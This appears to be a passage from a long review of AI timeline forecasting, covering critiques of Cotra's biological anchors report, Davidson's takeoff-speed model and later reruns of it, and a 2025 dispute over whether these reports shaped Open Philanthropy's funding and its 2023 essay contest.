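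Even before her adjustment, the paper's own rate was too slow. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 70% a year, which would close the gap in the example in 18 years. By 2022 there were signs of faster progress. A commenter on Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested a doubling every year.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still in doubt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that only a handful of people understand how much algorithmic progress matters. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, looks at how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. It predicts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Progress at the frontier may be slower, so this figure can't simply replace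 Epoch's. But such a wide range for the input that caused the most error in 2020 is a reason to doubt any precise date from a corrected model.

Cotra's hardware forecast was close on how fast prices would fall but wrong about the starting price. She reported in 2022 that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At her growth rate, that error equals a little under two years of growth.

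### The billion-dollar training run

Cotra forecast a billion-dollar training run by 2025. Superforecasters disagreed with this forecast in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was separate from the later review of Carlsmith's report. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organisers, reports that the superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithms.

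The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run was $35 million, nearly 30 times lower than Cotra's figure. Even the most aggressive figure in the comparison was $70 million. Their answer was for 2024, but a one-year difference cannot explain a gap of that size. They also expected spending to double only about every eight years after that. They had more recent information than Cotra, since they could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, more than two years after she finished her draft.

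*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* goes through such disagreements one at a time. Its author put little weight on the superforecasters' long-range forecasts of hardware prices because their forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked wrong. Alexander also favours Cotra on spending in his retrospective, but he scores the rate of growth and does not say whether any single run had cost $1 billion by 2025.

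Using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model lowers the chance that enough computation is available by 2030 from about 8% to about 3%. Her forecast was already too slow, and these inputs would have made it even slower, although the superforecasters had excellent records on short-term questions. Cotra may have done better because she had a reason to expect spending to rise. She thought companies would pay for larger models if larger models kept getting better.

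### Do brains tell us anything about machines?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is largely an imaginary dialogue, and it opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky's character replies that it is easy to predict AGI will come eventually, since brains show the problem can be solved, but people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away. Yudkowsky thought researchers could infer very little from the number of operations in a brain, or in evolution, about how many a machine built on other principles will need. He also expected them to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

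In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised, but still found the method useful. He read Cotra as estimating when developers could afford to reach transformative AI by brute force, using existing methods. On this reading, the unknown breakthroughs that Yudkowsky raised are no objection, because a better method would only make transformative AI arrive before the estimated date.

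This is a good defence of a claim like "probably this century", but not of the stronger claim many readers took from the report, that the best guess was a median of 2050. Cotra treated the numbers as more than a bound. In her 2022 update, she wrote that they had been close to her "all-things-considered probabilities" at the time.

Cotra's upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP may also be too low, because it covers only animal brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in. Simulating one would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. This matters little for the median, since Cotra gave the evolutionary anchor only 10% weight, but it weakens the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would almost certainly be enough.

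A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla gave Yudkowsky's complaint some support. It found that developers make the best use of their computation by training smaller models on more data. That makes capable AI cheaper to build, but it raised the estimate of the computation needed in Cotra's model, because she had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data. A commenter on her update objected that the old training method still worked, so finding a better one could only bring the date forward. Another asked why anyone should trust the brain comparison enough to let it reverse the obvious conclusion.

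Alexander thinks Yudkowsky has so far been wrong about the method but right about the date. By February 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and progress had followed fairly smooth trends. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because researchers found something else first, and early success for deep learning now looked likely. Alexander also noticed that the exotic anchors had hardly affected the report's answer. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result. He could not tell whether this was good design or luck.

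### Few inputs, each with one value

Two other critics accepted the framework and attacked its inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repackaged one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's Law. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford enough computation even to rerun evolution, and the anchors affect only the date. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had said how little time she spent on that forecast. He did not fault her for saying so, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. He misjudged which input would cause the trouble, but he was right that one or two inputs would decide the result and that nobody had examined them closely.

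In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty, because Cotra had entered central inputs, such as how fast computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, as single fixed values instead of distributions that change over time.

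In the simplified example, if effective compute might grow anywhere between 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, the same gap takes between 12 and 30 years to close, even without any uncertainty about the anchors. A model that included this uncertainty about growth would have given a higher probability of transformative AI by 2030 than the 8% in Cotra's model. Hobbhahn's own version had a median of 2036 and a 10% chance by 2025. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but his point about fixed values didn't depend on it.

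### Is the forecast unfalsifiable?

Cotra's headline forecast is hard to refute because almost any outcome is consistent with some part of it. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the median dates for her three scenarios as 2040 (aggressive), 2050 (best guess) and 2090 (conservative). Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 2% in the conservative scenario to 45% in the aggressive one. Her best guess also leaves about a 20% chance that it does not arrive this century.

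The economic definition makes the forecast harder to score. AI could do most of the work of scientists for several years before growth reached 30%, if it ever did, and people would disagree about whether the forecast had come true. Cotra also changed her threshold for transformative AI in 2022, so her medians of 2050 and 2040 are partly answers to different questions.

Anyone using the model can also change the weights on the anchors to get the date they already believed in. Hobbhahn changed them in his personal forecast to allow for pandemics, wars and other things the model leaves out, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution.

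The charge doesn't hold for the inputs, though. Cotra published figures for spending, prices and algorithms, and within five years others could compare them with events and see which one was wrong and by how much. The anchors that require less computation can also be tested. Each larger training run that fails to produce a transformative system is evidence against them, and Cotra used this reasoning to cut about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor's original range. The higher anchors may never be tested, because if transformative AI arrives with 10³⁰ FLOP, nobody will learn whether the methods of 2020 would have needed 10³⁸.

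## Davidson's takeoff model, and the dispute over the reports' effect on funding

Cotra assumed in her model that algorithms improve and computation gets cheaper at rates she chose in advance, however capable AI has become. Davidson dropped that assumption in his report, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. In his model, AI takes over a growing share of human work, including AI research and chip design, so each advance helps bring about the next. As AI becomes more valuable, it also attracts more investment.

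Davidson defines takeoff as the time from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI "could automate" a task if employers would profit from rearranging the work around AI, could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and had enough computation to replace everyone doing the task. Actual use may lag well behind. The 20% mark corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half goes to workers. Davidson admits that this starting point is fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the transformation would already be well under way.

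### The automation gap

The **automation gap**, which Davidson calls the "effective FLOP gap", is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the amount needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. His central estimate is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

He had no direct measurement, so he combined several rough clues. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap. Since 300 × 300 is 90,000, this suggests about five orders of magnitude.

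Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically" by his own account, to a brain ten times larger, which would give about 120 extra points, and judged that enough to cross the gap. A neural network ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training computation, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude.

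The gap may be small because it is hard to automate only part of a job, so an AI system good enough to do a fifth of the work may be nearly good enough to do all of it. But the first fifth might need training only on examples that last seconds, while the rest needs examples that last months. In that case, the difference in horizon alone would make the gap more than five orders of magnitude.

Four is therefore a compromise between lines of evidence whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The IQ comparison is the weakest because it puts all abilities on one scale. As Davidson points out, AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which would let quite limited systems automate a lot of work early and would widen the gap.

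Without any feedback, the time needed to cross the gap is:

years = 4 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth in effective compute)

This comes to ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the original settings of Davidson's online model, and 3.7 years if it grows 12-fold a year, the rate from later data.

### How the feedback works

As in Cotra's model, effective compute depends on spending, the quality of algorithms and the price of computation. Davidson's model advances in small time steps. At each step, it uses the largest training run so far to calculate what share of tasks AI could automate. That share affects the size of the economy and the speed of research on algorithms and chips, which in turn determine spending, algorithm quality and the price of computation at the next step. Davidson assumes that once AI could automate 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to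 its value and invest much more. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a field of research. People can then concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the amount of work done on every task. The gain could be larger, because AI copies may greatly outnumber the researchers they replace, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up the rest. With Davidson's guess for the strength of this bottleneck, a simplified version of the model puts the gain between these limits:

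1 ÷ (1 − share automated) and 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)³

Automating 20% of tasks therefore makes research 1.25 to about 2 times as fast. Automating 50% makes it 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating 75% makes it 4 to 64 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes late. The full model also allows for shortages of equipment and of computing power for experiments, which limit the gains.

In Davidson's full model, with his best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it helps. He also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and got a median of about three years. The median was lower than his best guess partly because he redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which favoured smaller gaps.

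Davidson's own estimate also has a median of three years, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. He got these figures by adjusting the simulated results by eye, adding some probability of a sudden jump in capability and lengthening most other cases to allow for practical delays. For tasks in AI research and chip design alone, his median is five years. He also expects AI to go from human level at all cognitive tasks to far beyond it in less than a year, unless people deliberately slow it down.

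Davidson's model also gives a median arrival date for AGI of 2043, using a slightly adjusted version of Cotra's distribution of training requirements. That is ten years earlier than her method gives. If the computation needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner, because weaker systems become useful earlier and have longer to speed up the research.

### Rerunning the model with newer data

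With its best-guess settings, the online version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2040 for full automation. In 2025 John Crox reran it with each of two changes alone and with both together.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Computation needed for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

For the first change, Crox used Epoch AI's data, which implied that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. For the second, he guessed that the best models of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Under Davidson's settings, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% would take a little over five. That lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP.

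The second change is more open to dispute. Crox thought any figure from 1% to 10% was reasonable, and acknowledged that it was hard to base one on data. Part of his evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had found that the best models of late 2024 did about as well on research-engineering tasks as human researchers given roughly four hours. Nobody has a reliable way to convert this measure of ability into a percentage of all the tasks in AI research.

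These results complicate the account in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where Epoch's growth figures alone bring the date to 2030. In Crox's own runs, those figures move the date only to late 2034, and it reaches 2030 only if the training requirement is also lowered. Crox's headline date of 2030 differs from the late 2028 in the table because it is an average across scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035.

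The two accounts also use different growth rates. Alexander compares 3.6-fold yearly growth with 10.7-fold, while Crox compares 2.5-fold with 12-fold. Crox's lower figure is for the online model's original settings, in which hardware improves very slowly at first. The higher figures differ mainly in rounding, since both multiply a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a roughly fourfold increase in computation. The choice of rates matters little for the conclusion. With Alexander's figures, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about seven years at the lower rate and four at the higher one.

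### Praise, a criticism and a successor

Kokotajlo thought Davidson had done for takeoff speeds what Cotra had done for timelines, and he expected later work to build on the model instead of starting over. He urged readers to spend ten minutes changing its inputs. He himself lowered the training requirement to 3×10²⁹ FLOP, narrowed the gap to two orders of magnitude and doubled the returns to software research. With those changes, progress in the model became explosive in mid-2028, about when he had expected it in a story written almost two years earlier.

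This shows how easy the model is to rerun, and how easily users can make it agree with what they already believe. Yudkowsky made the latter complaint when Kokotajlo used Cotra's spreadsheet in a similar way, and asked why he did not admit that Kokotajlo's intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions.

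One critic read the model's code and found an assumption that few users would notice. The program calculates the requirements for low levels of automation from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation, so widening that gap makes the earliest tasks easier to automate. If new evidence showed that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson thought, but nothing changed at the 20% mark, the computation needed for 5% automation should stay the same. In the model, it falls more than tenfold, from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, and the surge in investment arrives about two and a half years earlier.

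Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched closely together in difficulty above the 20% mark, one should expect them to be bunched more closely below it too, other things being equal. That is a reasonable default when nobody knows the true pattern, but it is a substantial assumption about the economy. With the critic's alternative, the same change in the evidence gives a takeoff of 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson had discussed the critique before publication with its author, who said Davidson had improved it considerably.

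The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a successor in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) keeps the idea that computation and better algorithms drive progress and that AI speeds up the research, but estimates the distance left to go differently. The team extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people, instead of starting from the human brain. They also replace Davidson's single percentage of automated tasks with two skills, coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy, which Davidson included.

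In its previous model, the group forecast that AI would be able to do all the coding at an AI company in 2027 or 2028. Its new forecast was three to five years later, mainly because the group now expected partial automation to speed up research less. This lower estimate is the change most relevant to Davidson's feedback loop. The group thought AI was probably already having some effect on research, but could not tell how large it was.

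After that milestone, in some runs of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI that can do all AI research becomes superintelligent within months, while in others progress stalls until more computation is available. Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from full automation of coding to superintelligence would take less than a year. Davidson's forecast of less than a year covers only the last part of that period, so the two forecasts don't directly conflict, but the new model makes a fast final stage look much less certain. Kokotajlo considered it the best available model of the process but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines.

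In Davidson's model, most of the acceleration comes near the end, so weak early effects would not refute his loop. In Crox's main scenario, AI's help barely changes the overall pace of progress until AI can automate more than 80% of AI research. This makes the assumption hard to test while there is still time to act on the result.

### Did the reports control the money?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky turned from the reports' accuracy to their influence. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to use money and careers to do the most good, of having held bad beliefs about AI. He said these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that the organisations promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's 30-year median and Carlsmith's 5% risk. He recalled staff telling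 him in person that the two reports represented the views that would determine his institute's chances of a grant.

Yudkowsky asked for evidence against this. He wanted to see that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner or thought ruin more likely had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. It was not enough that staff had disagreed in private or posted on forums.

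People who replied accepted part of the criticism. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that, if the organisation had to be assigned a single view around 2020, it would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders, he said, usually prefer to act on scenarios where AI comes soon and the danger is high, because those are easier to influence. He also recalled a staff member refusing to tell him their opinion, so that grantees would not adjust their own views to match.

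Another commenter went further. He had the impression that most AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's thresholds, though he was unsure how to measure this. Yudkowsky answered that money given "just in case" tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good, which changes the charge somewhat. If most of the money went to dangerous, near-term scenarios, the official median did not determine which scenarios were funded, although it could still have affected which projects staff found persuasive and how urgently they acted.

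Davidson's report is a possible counterexample, because its median for AGI was ten years earlier than Cotra's. An engineer who worked on the model wrote in the same thread that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT was released. This is good evidence against an objection Yudkowsky's supporters could raise, that Open Philanthropy published the report only once ChatGPT had made shorter timelines respectable. The early work still does not meet Yudkowsky's standard, because an unpublished spreadsheet does not direct grants or put an organisation's reputation behind a view.

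A third recollection partly supports each side. A commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people he understood to be close to Open Philanthropy or senior advisers to it. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared that open discussion would attract people to AI without making them worry about the risk. If this is accurate, shorter timelines had some influence on people close to the funder, but the public heard less about them.

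The charge was weakest when applied to Oxford, then a centre of the movement. The philosopher Toby Ord reported in the replies to Yudkowsky that he had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their AGI timelines in 2017. Five gave medians between 2032 and 2035, one gave 2024, and the other two gave 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight therefore expected AI much sooner than Cotra's report did, but their answers are not direct evidence about Open Philanthropy's grants.

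Other replies disputed that the reports were a failure. Owen Cotton-Barratt had not agreed with all of their conclusions, but he saw the reports as honest attempts to put reasoning in public where others could challenge it. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were earnest but thought they had still failed at the hard problem of keeping their beliefs from drifting toward what suited their funders and friends.

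### The essay contest

Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, the AI Worldviews Contest, which he said had predictably given all the prize money to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

The contest drew 135 entries, and the judges gave six prizes worth $225,000 in total. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years, and to one arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves safety measures behind. The other winners included *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Only the sixth title, on estimating the chance of catastrophe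 from comparable past events, does not clearly show which way the essay argues. A separate $75,000 prize went to the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters had expected much less spending on AI than Cotra did.

Yudkowsky's description of the results is therefore close to right. The contest's organiser told a commenter that it was unsurprising that the best challenges argued for less worry, since the judges were already worried. But this explains only half of the pattern, because the judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and an argument that AI would come much sooner would also have challenged most of them. Hobbhahn's essay on faster algorithmic progress, which has held up well, won nothing.

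The results do not show why the judges chose those winners. Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners. The contest also took place after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show what determined grants before then.

Nobody in the dispute produced records of which proposals Open Philanthropy had turned down, or of the timelines and risk estimates staff used when deciding. Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him could be accurate, and so could the staff's defenders' memory of where the money went, since Open Philanthropy might have funded plenty of work on near-term danger and still turned away people who thought that danger was almost certain.
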